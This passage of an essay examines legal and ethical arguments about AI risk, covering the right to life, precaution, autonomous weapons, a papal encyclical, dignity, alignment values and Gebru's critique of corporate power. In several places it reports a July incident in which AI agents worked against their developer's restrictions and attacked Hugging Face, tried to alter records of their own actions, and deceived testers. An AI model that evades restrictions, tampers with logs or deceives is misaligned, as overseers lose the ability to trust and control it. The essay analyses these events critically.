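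Druzin and colleagues reply that judges apply a looser test to dangerous activities. One of their examples is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip in 1993 that killed 39 people who lived beside it. The Court held Turkey responsible without asking whether officials could have known which people would die. Druzin and colleagues describe rulings like this as covering threats that had yet to materialise. But the methane had exploded long before the judges heard the case, and officials had ignored a familiar danger that experts had warned about two years before the explosion.

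The climate rulings concern more distant threats. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained that Australia had not protected them from rising seas. Druzin and colleagues cite the case because the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life 10 to 15 years away, but they do not mention that the islanders lost their right-to-life claim. Most members of the Committee thought that 10 to 15 years left Australia time to protect or relocate them. The Committee did find that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home and family life and to their culture.

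Other climate judgments are similarly mixed. In 2024 the European Court ruled for an association of older Swiss women who said that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming, but it relied on the right to private and family life and did not decide the claim about the right to life. The best precedent for Druzin and colleagues may be *Urgenda* (2019), in which the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions, partly to protect the right to life. The court held that a risk can be "immediate" even if it will take decades to materialise, as long as it directly threatens the people concerned.

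But the Dutch government accepted the basic science of climate change, and governments have no comparable agreement about AI. Druzin and colleagues distinguish between risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence scientists dispute, and they place human extinction by AI in the last group. Climate rulings therefore support applying the right to life to distant dangers, but give much less support for applying it to doubtful ones.

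Their evidence of danger is also weaker than it looks. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. They then say "these respondents" put the odds of a species-ending catastrophe at 10% or higher. That figure comes from a different survey, in which just under half of those who answered gave odds of at least 10% for an outcome as bad as extinction.

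The evidence has grown since they wrote. In the July incident, agents cooperated against their developer's restrictions, and company employees have publicly warned of human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said tests had shown that leading models can deceive people, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. A government that has read all this and received Türk's letter would find it hard to argue later that it could not have known of any danger. However, it can most clearly foresee another escape or a destructive cyberattack. That is enough to require it to supervise the companies, but it does not establish that extinction is foreseeable in the legal sense.

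### Precaution outside environmental law

To close this gap, Druzin and colleagues use the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known wording is in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. During climate negotiations in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador explained why small islands could not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The same worry applies to AI, because only an actual permanent loss of control would conclusively prove that one is possible.

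Taken literally, the Rio wording tells governments not to use uncertainty as a reason for delay, but does not tell them to act. Some lawyers therefore think that precaution merely permits regulation, for example by helping a state defend an import restriction while scientists still disagree. Others think that it requires states to act. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states fail in their duty of care if they disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". If that standard applied to AI, the events of July would probably count as such indications.

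It is much less certain whether the precautionary principle applies to AI. Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of international law, but their own footnotes contain considerable evidence against this. In 1998 the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization said that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks the principle imposes real duties, argued in 2007 that in general international law it covers only the environment. The tribunal that ruled on seabed mining saw only a "trend" towards making it customary law.

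Druzin and colleagues would not need a general principle if human rights law already included precaution. The Committee endorses a precautionary approach in General Comment 36, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that states must follow one to protect life. Because both passages are about the environment, Druzin and colleagues extend them to AI by arguing that judges should interpret rights so that they protect people in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, who said that "it is not possible to intervene at the very last minute". This is a good reason for courts to extend precaution to AI, but it is weaker as evidence that states already have that obligation, which is what Druzin and colleagues set out to show.

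They go furthest in arguing that governments should reverse the burden of proof and keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible adverse effects, including any existential threat. They concede that this version of precaution lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. Nobody fully understands even the AI models already in use, so their proposal would in practice ban new ones.

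### Lives that AI might save

Regulation could also cost lives. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which Druzin and colleagues quote, encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for instance against outbreaks of disease. If a safety rule delayed a cure by five years, some patients would die waiting. The American law professor John McGinnis would wait until regulators know more before regulating AI for existential risk, because he thinks the benefits are certain and the danger speculative. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle forbids all courses of action, including regulation, because all of them carry some risk.

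Druzin and colleagues answer that Sunstein made an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. In such cases he favoured a large margin of safety, with regulators choosing the cheapest effective measures. The exception does not fit AI perfectly, because Christiano and Hubinger now assign probabilities to catastrophe. But if the probability is anywhere near 10%, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify a great deal of regulation. McGinnis's advice to wait is sensible only if the danger will become clear while people can still act. Waiting is a poor strategy against some of the systems in Carlsmith's argument, which behave well until people can no longer resist them.

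Compulsory incident reports and outside testing, both of which Türk wants, would delay few cures, so states might owe people these measures even if the danger were quite small. A long halt to development would delay more cures and so would need much stronger evidence. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models, published in July 2025, already includes a provision for developers to assess the risk of loss of control.

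### People in other countries

The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, as Türk observed in his letter, while most of the people they might endanger live elsewhere. In General Comment 36, the Committee says states must stop companies on their territory from directly and foreseeably harming the right to life abroad. The Inter-American Court took a similar view of pollution in 2017, and Druzin and colleagues apply both to AI.

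The European Court has been more cautious. In 2024 it rejected a climate case that six young Portuguese people had brought against Portugal and 32 other countries. It dismissed the claim against Portugal because the six had not first gone to Portuguese courts. It held that the other countries had no jurisdiction over people living in Portugal, even though emissions from those countries affected them.

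The two countries that matter most have also accepted few obligations. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but has long maintained that it does not apply outside American territory, and it does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. According to Farge, the United States also withdrew from the work of the Human Rights Council in 2025 and opposed Türk's second term. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is part of customary law, which binds every state. That is well established for the ban on arbitrary killing, but far from established for a duty to regulate software on uncertain evidence to protect foreigners.

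This dispute may matter less for extinction than for climate change. An AI that could kill everyone would threaten people in the United States too, so the United States could owe regulation to its own residents, and everyone else would also benefit. The argument is harder to make for lesser catastrophes, because an American model might help someone attack a hospital system in Kenya while people in the United States remain safe.

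A further difficulty is that courts usually require complainants to show that a danger affects them in particular, which is hard when it threatens everyone. In the Swiss climate case, the European Court rejected the four individual women's complaints for this reason and heard only their association's. An ordinary Londoner who sued Britain for failing to regulate Google DeepMind, which is based in the city, could expect the same objection.

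### People not yet born

In his letter, Türk wrote of "generations of humanity to come" and said that people now entering adulthood would inherit decisions in which they had no say. Those young people already have human rights, but it is much less clear that people who do not yet exist have any.

Article 6 protects "every human being", which most naturally means human beings who exist. In General Comment 36, the Committee says that climate change threatens the ability of future generations to enjoy the right to life, but it does not say that they hold the right now. National courts have taken different approaches. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to sue over logging on behalf of future generations. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court held that future people could not yet have enforceable rights. It ruled for young people who were already alive, because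 weak climate targets would force drastic restrictions on them later.

Killing eight billion living people would violate the right to life on any reading, so an argument about extinction does not need to appeal to the unborn. But an argument based only on the living leaves out much of the loss that concerns Bostrom and Ord, the whole future that those people and their descendants might have had. If everyone freely chose to stop having children, humanity would end and lose that future, though nobody's right to life would be at stake. The right to life also gives little basis for condemning an inescapable dystopia in which the rulers kill nobody. That outcome would violate other rights, such as liberty and political participation, but Druzin and colleagues deliberately confine their argument to the right to life.

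### Autonomous weapons

Human rights advocates opposed fully autonomous weapons long before Türk spoke of existential risk. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012 and launched an international campaign with other groups the following year. Scientists who appealed for AI red lines in 2025 gave such weapons as an example, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). In his speech, Türk said he was "horrified" by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August. Ukraine had reportedly tested such weapons in the field too. Türk called for an urgent prohibition of weapons that can take lives without human involvement.

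A strike of this kind can happen while the army remains in control of the drone. The army chooses to launch it, wants it to kill, and may be able to call it back, but no person decides on each death. Supporters of a ban object to such strikes even when the drone works as the army intends. If a swarm of drones kept attacking after its commanders had ordered a ceasefire, the commanders would also have lost control.

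The legal position is also simpler. An army belongs to the state, so its killings fall under the state's negative obligation, and nobody has to show that officials should have foreseen what a private company's product would do. In General Comment 36, the Committee says that states should not develop and use these weapons unless they have first established that their use complies with Article 6. This precautionary rule concerns AI rather than the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon, so it may be a better foundation for Druzin and colleagues' argument than the climate rulings.

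The right to life does not rule out every autonomous weapon. In war, a killing that complies with humanitarian law is not normally arbitrary, so a machine that reliably attacked only lawful targets might satisfy Article 6. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that such machines could one day kill fewer civilians than frightened or angry soldiers do. If so, the right to life would give armies a reason to use them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, suggested in 2013, on grounds of human dignity, that it might be wrong to let machines decide who dies even if they made fewer mistakes than people.

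## The argument from human dignity

Heyns's objection to autonomous weapons did not depend on how many people they would kill. A similar objection can be made to machines that sentence criminals, diagnose patients or comfort children. Even if the machines did all of this well, people might gradually stop judging for themselves, taking responsibility for what they do and looking after one another. On this view, that loss could be the worst harm AI can do, even if humanity survived.

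Two recent works make the case at length. In *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), presented on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV argues from Catholic teaching. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with character.

### Leo XIV's encyclical

Pope Leo used his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to make the ethics of AI a religious duty, as Pope Francis had done with climate change, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026). Much of the encyclical's first two chapters is about the biblical teaching that God made people in his image. Catholics base their idea of human dignity on this teaching. They hold that every person has equal worth, whatever their abilities or usefulness.

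Leo turns to AI in the third chapter. In paragraph 98 he warns that any statement about AI's risks may soon be out of date, and that even the designers only partly understand their systems. He calls the systems more "cultivated" than "built", because developers create a framework within which the intelligence "grows". He asks for more scientific research and for moral and spiritual discernment.

Leo is far more confident in paragraph 99. He writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and have no conscience. They can simulate empathy, but "they do not understand what they produce", and they cannot bear responsibility for the consequences. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds the two paragraphs in some tension, though perhaps not quite contradictory. If nobody knows how these systems work inside, it is hard to be sure what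 they lack. Leo could answer that he is relying on an account of what a person is, and that inspecting a model would not change that account.

In paragraphs 102 to 105, Leo accepts that handing decisions to AI can be efficient, but argues that if machines cannot bear responsibility, people must, including the developers who make the design choices. An American case shows how hard that can be. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison referred to his score from COMPAS, the program that ProPublica later examined. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, ruling that judges may consider such scores as long as the scores do not determine the sentence. The judge remained responsible for the sentence but could not have explained how the program reached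 its result.

Haggstrom thinks AI very likely generated large parts of the encyclical itself, citing analyses by two other writers, one of whom named Anthropic's Claude as the likely assistant. Popes have long used human drafters, and Leo is responsible for the text regardless of who or what drafted it. But choosing words is part of judging, so if Haggstrom is right, Leo or his staff delegated to AI some of the work that Leo asks people to keep.

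In paragraph 110 Leo calls on the world to "disarm" AI, by which he means more than banning weapons. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), describes the aim as acting before technology weakens human relationships, critical thinking and peace. At the presentation Leo said that "when technology weakens our critical sense, peace itself is at risk." He also criticises a "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", a passage that Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) quotes with approval. Disarming AI therefore seems to mean taking it out of a contest for dominance without abandoning it.

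In paragraphs 112 to 117, Leo opposes an anti-human vision of progress, which values power and efficiency above people. He criticises transhumanism, the movement to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, though with some qualifications. This puts him at odds with Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Leo writes in paragraph 99 that people grow through "choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity". For him, a humanity that kept its limits and went on growing in this way would not have failed.

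Leo does not discuss superintelligence or loss of control anywhere in the encyclical, including the passages on work and war. Transformer compares parts of it to "an AI ethics paper from 2022" and points out that the Vatican had gone further before. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note by two Vatican departments from January 2025, discussed human-level AI and reported researchers' fears that machines able to kill autonomously could threaten humanity's survival. Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, has said that nobody should develop superintelligence without sufficient oversight. Haggstrom thinks Leo's silence will lead readers to believe the risk of extinction is too remote to take seriously.

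### Vallor's mirror

Vallor told New Humanist (2024) that AI systems are "mathematical mirrors of our minds", not minds. Developers train them on records of what people have said and done. In *The AI Mirror*, a review of Vallor's book, Lee (2025) therefore sees a danger in mistaking a projection of the past for an account of what people could become. Vallor draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who held that people have to make themselves. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror*, she opens by asking what people lose when self-knowledge gives way to "the predictive power of an opaque algorithm".

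The Christian magazine Comment quotes Vallor as saying that "we acquire virtues by doing", an idea that goes back to Aristotle. People become fair by settling disputes and brave by facing things that frighten them. If automated reasoning makes moral and political judgements for them, they lose that practice and undergo what Vallor calls "moral deskilling". She thinks that company heads and politicians who warn of existential risk "profoundly misunderstand the risk AI poses to humanity".

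In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor describes an argument with Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023. She asked him how a machine without empathy or moral intelligence could be "superhuman" merely because it solved problems faster. Bengio asked whether she didn't think her own brain was a machine. Vallor concluded that they disagreed about human beings, not about machine learning. Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on a wide range of tasks, and OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work. But playing with a child is not a task with an efficient solution, and Vallor fears that people who accept these definitions will come to see themselves as slow machines.

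Vallor's complaint about the word "superhuman" is fair as a point about self-respect, but it does little to rebut Bengio's warning. A system that hacks and plans better than any person could be dangerous even if it were bad at caring for children. Vallor agrees with Bengio that unpredictable AI in power grids and armies is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it.

### A version without religion

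The argument needs neither God nor a soul. A secular version has four premises:

1. Judging for oneself, taking responsibility and caring for others are part of a good life, as well as means to good results.
2. People acquire and keep these abilities by using them.
3. AI makes it easy, and often sensible, for each person to use them less.
4. If nearly everyone gave them up, humanity would lose something that safety and comfort could not replace.

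It follows that an AI future could be disastrous even if everyone in it was healthy, well fed and content.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for the first premise in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and thought most would refuse to plug in because they want to do things and to be a certain kind of person. But in 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by telling people they were already in such a machine, and many preferred to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore be a preference for whatever life one already has.

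A writer in Prospect defends the second premise by calling learning "the source of human character", because working things out teaches people to test ideas and to recognise what they do not know. Some evidence for the premise comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth about 28% of the time before AI was introduced and about 22% of the time afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Spotting growths is also very different from moral judgement, for which there is much less evidence of this kind.

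The third premise makes the problem hard to solve. If a program is more accurate than a doctor, she should probably use it, and her patients would have reason to complain if she refused. Millions of such choices could each be right and still leave a society in which hardly anyone can judge a difficult case.

The word "dignity" also raises a puzzle. If a person's worth does not depend on ability, people who lose the ability to judge still have all their dignity, just as newborns and people with severe dementia do. *Dignitas Infinita*, published by the Vatican's doctrinal office in 2024, addresses this by separating the dignity that every person always has from the dignity of how a person acts, is able to live and experiences life. A secular writer can make the same distinction. People who have given up their judgement are worth as much as anyone else, which is why depriving them of it would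 wrong them.

### Whose values?

In paragraph 107 Leo applies this concern to alignment, arguing that making machines more moral is not enough if a few people decide what morality means. Those who control AI would then impose "their own moral vision", which would become "the invisible infrastructure of these systems". He wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks involved, shared standards of social justice, and politics that can slow things down.

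Critics of alignment research often object that whoever trains a model decides how it will behave, usually without asking the people who will live with the result. People disagree deeply about religion, sex, punishment and how far the state should interfere in their lives. A model that talks to a billion of them has to handle these subjects somehow, and even a refusal to answer reflects a view about what is fit to discuss. An "aligned" model is therefore aligned with somebody in particular. Better values would not fully meet the objection, since a company might choose excellent ones and still have no right to choose for everyone. The objection would also apply to a single government ministry or a committee of philosophers, so it is separate from the worry about how much power a few companies hold.

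Safety researchers reply that a system nobody can steer does not serve anyone's values. If a world parliament agreed on perfect principles but training instilled something else, the vote would have achieved nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed neither OpenAI's restrictions nor anybody's considered moral view. The reply is correct about what democratic control requires. Haggstrom, who worries a great deal about misaligned superintelligence, still calls paragraph 107 "good stuff".

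The choice of values can't necessarily wait until engineers have solved the technical problem. In Christiano's technique of training on people's ratings, someone has to recruit the raters and tell them what a good answer is. A company that learned to steer a very powerful system before anyone had settled who should direct it would already be directing it.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid choosing by proposing that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. Somebody would still have to define this improved humanity, and actual people would not have the chance to argue with its conclusions that Leo wants to protect.

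Later researchers have asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of their ideas overlapped with the rules Anthropic had already written. A model trained on the public's rules did as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias on nine social characteristics. But Anthropic chose the sample, screened the proposals and turned them into training instructions, and people outside the United States, about 95% of humanity, had no say.

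In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for one model to serve people who disagree. Asked whether assisted dying should be legal, the model could set out the range of reasonable answers. It could answer from whichever viewpoint the user requested, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. Or it could give each answer as often as people in a given population hold that view. All three suit conversation better than action, because a model that manages a hospital's waiting list, for example, has to put one patient first.

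Whoever decides which answers raters compare can also change what a model learns to value. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that standard training on ratings combines disagreeing raters in the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count, which rewards an answer for how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. If each pair comes up equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of those against A and all of those against C, an average of 70%, so training favours B even though most raters like A best. If C were left out, A would win. Hardly anyone outside the company would notice the effect of such a choice, which is close to what Leo means by invisible infrastructure.

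This research makes it easier to find out what people want from a model. Leo also asks that people have the power to refuse or delay the model, which the research does not give them.

### Is dignity too vague to guide policy?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is "a useless concept" in medical ethics, because it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. Courts have used it in ways that are hard to predict. In the 1990s French authorities banned "dwarf-tossing", a show in which people threw a man with dwarfism, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the ban on grounds of dignity. Manuel Wackenheim, the man who was thrown, said that losing his job was the real injury to his dignity. He took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee and lost in 2002.

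In other cases, dignity has been the basis for rules clear enough for a judge to apply. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because doing so would have treated the innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. EU data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan.

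Rules like the second are easy to satisfy on paper. Ben Green studied 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and found in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. An official who approves the computer's recommendation every few seconds is not exercising judgement. A policy consistent with Leo's argument would have to give the official time, information and real freedom to disagree, all of which cost money.

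Dignity is much less help in deciding which tasks to hand over to AI. Vallor herself would happily give it tax forms, environmental cleanup and infrastructure maintenance. Sentencing seems different, but most work falls somewhere in between. If a program allocated donated kidneys in a way that saved more patients, people could appeal to dignity either to defend the program or to oppose it. Transformer finds the encyclical's section on jobs vague too. Leo recommends retraining, which can help with small-scale unemployment but not with job losses on the scale AI companies hope for. He also calls for new kinds of tax without giving specifics.

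### Could people recover what they gave up?

Vallor draws on the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who wrote in 1984 that people feel the value of an activity most sharply when technology has almost replaced it. Cooking gained prestige after the microwave oven arrived, and the treadmill did not end outdoor running. Vallor hopes that AI will provoke a similar revival in education, work and the arts. A reviewer in Physics World calls her insights "ultimately hopeful".

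Institutions can also correct harmful practices. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because it was concerned that constant use of automatic systems was weakening their skills. Children are born able to learn judgement, even if their parents have lost it. Such a loss is therefore easier to reverse than extinction, and if people reversed it after a century or two, it would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

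But Borgmann's examples are of losses that people could notice and reverse. People who relied on microwaves could still tell that their meals had got worse, and they had cookbooks and relatives who could cook. A decline in judgement would be harder to notice, because people would need good judgement to notice it. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells while a machine meets all their needs. When it begins to fail, they get used to the faults, and nobody understands the whole machine well enough to repair it.

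The loss would be most likely to last if machines also held the power, even as benevolent guardians, because they might not let people take back decision-making. In that case, the argument from dignity is incomplete without the safety researchers' work on keeping AI under control, which Leo left out.

### Olah's remarks and the question of understanding

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into what happens inside AI models, spoke at the encyclical's presentation. He began *Address by Christopher Olah* (Olah, 2026) by admitting that every leading laboratory, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures, as well as "pride and ambition", that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for informed critics to tell the laboratories when they are failing.

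Olah agreed with Leo that developers grow AI models more than they engineer them, and compared the process to bringing a fictional character to life. He said that building the character takes mathematics and programming, but that which character to choose is more clearly a question for religion, philosophy and society at large. He thereby conceded much of paragraph 107, though he did not propose giving anyone outside the companies a veto.

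He asked for the Church's help on three matters. One was the duty to the world's poor if AI displaces workers on a very large scale, since no mechanism exists for sharing the gains between countries. Another was what it would mean for people and families to flourish when AI is widespread. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, although he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier.

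Olah's third subject was the nature of the models. He said his team keeps finding "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and added, "I don't know what that means". Haggstrom takes this as a polite hint that paragraph 99 is wrong. Olah did not strictly contradict the pope, because a state can affect behaviour somewhat as fear does without the model feeling anything. But he expressed less certainty than Leo about whether models have feelings, although he has far more direct evidence on the question.

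Other experts are just as divided. Geoffrey Hinton believes that language models develop some sense of what words mean, according to Nautilus. Vallor told the same magazine that Hinton is "so far out over his skis" on knowledge and experience, because brains and models are only superficially alike. Haggstrom responds to such doubts by arguing that brains are intelligent even though they consist of mindless particles, so simple components don't rule out intelligence. He concedes that Leo, who believes in immortal souls, can consistently reject this argument, but thinks secular sceptics cannot.

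Haggstrom suspects that paragraph 99 also explains why Leo ignored existential risk. If so, Leo made a mistake, because Carlsmith's argument does not require machines to feel or understand in Leo's sense.

Part of the argument from dignity depends on what machines lack. If an AI could bear responsibility, leaving a decision to it might be no worse than leaving one to a trusted judge. If it could truly care, a lonely patient in its company would be less alone. The claim that people need practice in making decisions holds either way, because a person whose wise and loving friend made every decision for them would never learn to decide. It also becomes more pressing as AI improves, because people have more reason to rely on better advice.

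## The argument from injustice and concentrated power

Leo and Vallor worry about people gradually handing over their judgement to machines, but many of the people AI has hurt so far were harmed by someone else's use of it. A government office or an employer used software to make a decision about them, got it wrong and left them to prove the mistake. A loose group of researchers and campaigners, of whom Timnit Gebru is the best known, consider this the grave danger of AI. They think the fear of machines seizing power is largely a story that suits AI companies.

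They argue first that AI already does serious harm, mostly to people with little power to resist it. Companies and governments cause this harm when they decide what to build and whom to use it on, and describing the software as an agent hides those decisions. Because a few organisations control the technology, the people they harm have little chance of undoing the damage. The argument doesn't depend on how intelligent AI becomes, so it doesn't need a probability estimate like Carlsmith's. Its evidence comes from audits, court records and victims' testimony.

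### From *Stochastic Parrots* to *The AI Con*

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues published a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They also warned about prejudice in the training text and the environmental harm from training. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team when they wrote it. Her managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove her name, and she lost her job in the dispute that followed. She said Google had fired her, but the company said she had resigned.

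In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, cited the paper in an open letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023).

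Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that the signatories worried about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring present harms a privilege that some people do not have, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

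Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They say that people who fear AI and people who promote it are "two sides of the same coin", since both groups think its development is inevitable and expect it to become autonomous and powerful. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes the passage for readers alarmed by September's warnings, along with the book's conclusion that there is little or no evidence for the feared scenarios. The comparison fits company heads who warn about AI while building it, but it fits the signatories of the pause letter less well, because people who ask for a halt must think one is possible.

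Gebru made much the same case in interviews from September to November 2026. In Duran's *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she says the industry's coded message is that the "machine god" will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She also recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether the real existential risk was climate change. Musk answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. That difference matters under Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Gebru thinks billionaires dwell on extinction because they are too privileged to imagine anything else threatening them.

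### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

One of the best-documented cases of harm comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and checks the claims afterwards. From 2013 it used a self-learning program to score applications for risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. The program took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and people on low incomes were more likely to get high scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that officials saw the score but not the reasons for it.

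A parent who made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, could have to repay a whole year's benefits. Many debts ran to tens of thousands of euros, and the authority refused manageable payment plans to people it had labelled fraudsters. Parents lost homes, jobs and marriages. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020. The government resigned a month later, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election.

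The affair strongly supports the claim that harm falls on people with the least power. Immigrants and poor families suffered most and were least able to pay for a lawyer. It also supports the claim that people cause the harm. Officials chose which factors the program used, politicians demanded a crackdown on fraud, and until 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that parents must repay everything.

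It is less clear how much of the damage AI caused. The repayment rule was older than the program and would have ruined families even if officials had picked them without a computer. Investigators also singled out many of the victims by targeting particular childcare agencies. One could reasonably blame the scandal mainly on welfare law and only partly on software.

Gebru's allies could accept that description, because they object to how institutions use technology. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, a human rights version of the argument, treats AI mainly as something that speeds up and enlarges existing threats to rights. Its examples include welfare systems, facial recognition in public places and Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. It argues that no new rights are needed, because the rights to privacy, equal treatment and an effective remedy already apply.

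This version has a stronger legal basis than Druzin and colleagues' argument from the right to life. When a tax authority discriminates against its own residents, the state itself breaks a negative obligation, so the problem of foreseeability does not arise. The victims can also be identified and can bring complaints. But the argument covers fewer dangers, because a court would have little basis for acting until an AI system had injured someone or was about to.

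### Who is responsible for what software does

Gebru accepts that AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July but rejects the usual description of the attack. Speaking to Wired in September, she asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" (quoted on Mastodon by Moskovitz, 2026). When a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly, and builders need permits before they start.

In October she applied this to OpenAI in an interview with the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). She argues that researchers trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them without isolating them properly, and the models did what they had been trained to do. In her view, talk of a powerful model that "escaped" turns an embarrassing mistake into an advertisement. She also imagines a chatbot telling a child something dangerous, and the company behind it arguing that the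 chatbot said it, not the company.

Air Canada has already tried a defence like this. When his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt bought full-price tickets because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount later. Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

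The case shows that Gebru's worry is realistic, but also that the excuse can fail. The law has long held people responsible for the actions of other agents. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, and an employer for an employee's negligence. Calling a model an agent therefore does not have to excuse the company that runs it. It could even increase the company's duty, just as a dog owner has a greater duty if they know the dog is aggressive.

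The bridge comparison also leaves out what made July's events unusual. METR found agents looking for ways to alter the records of what they had done, and a bridge does not change its behavior when inspectors stand on it. An engineer who wants to contain such a system has to ask what it is trying to achieve and how it will respond to an obstacle, and she can do that while still blaming OpenAI for everything that happened.

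Gebru is mainly concerned with what companies gain from the story. On 29 September Donald Trump and technology executives including Musk and Dario Amodei signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). Gebru called the event a performance and sees it as a step towards regulatory capture. Democracy Now! quotes her as saying that the companies want to police themselves to avoid being "liable through existing laws".

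### Unreliable and powerful at once

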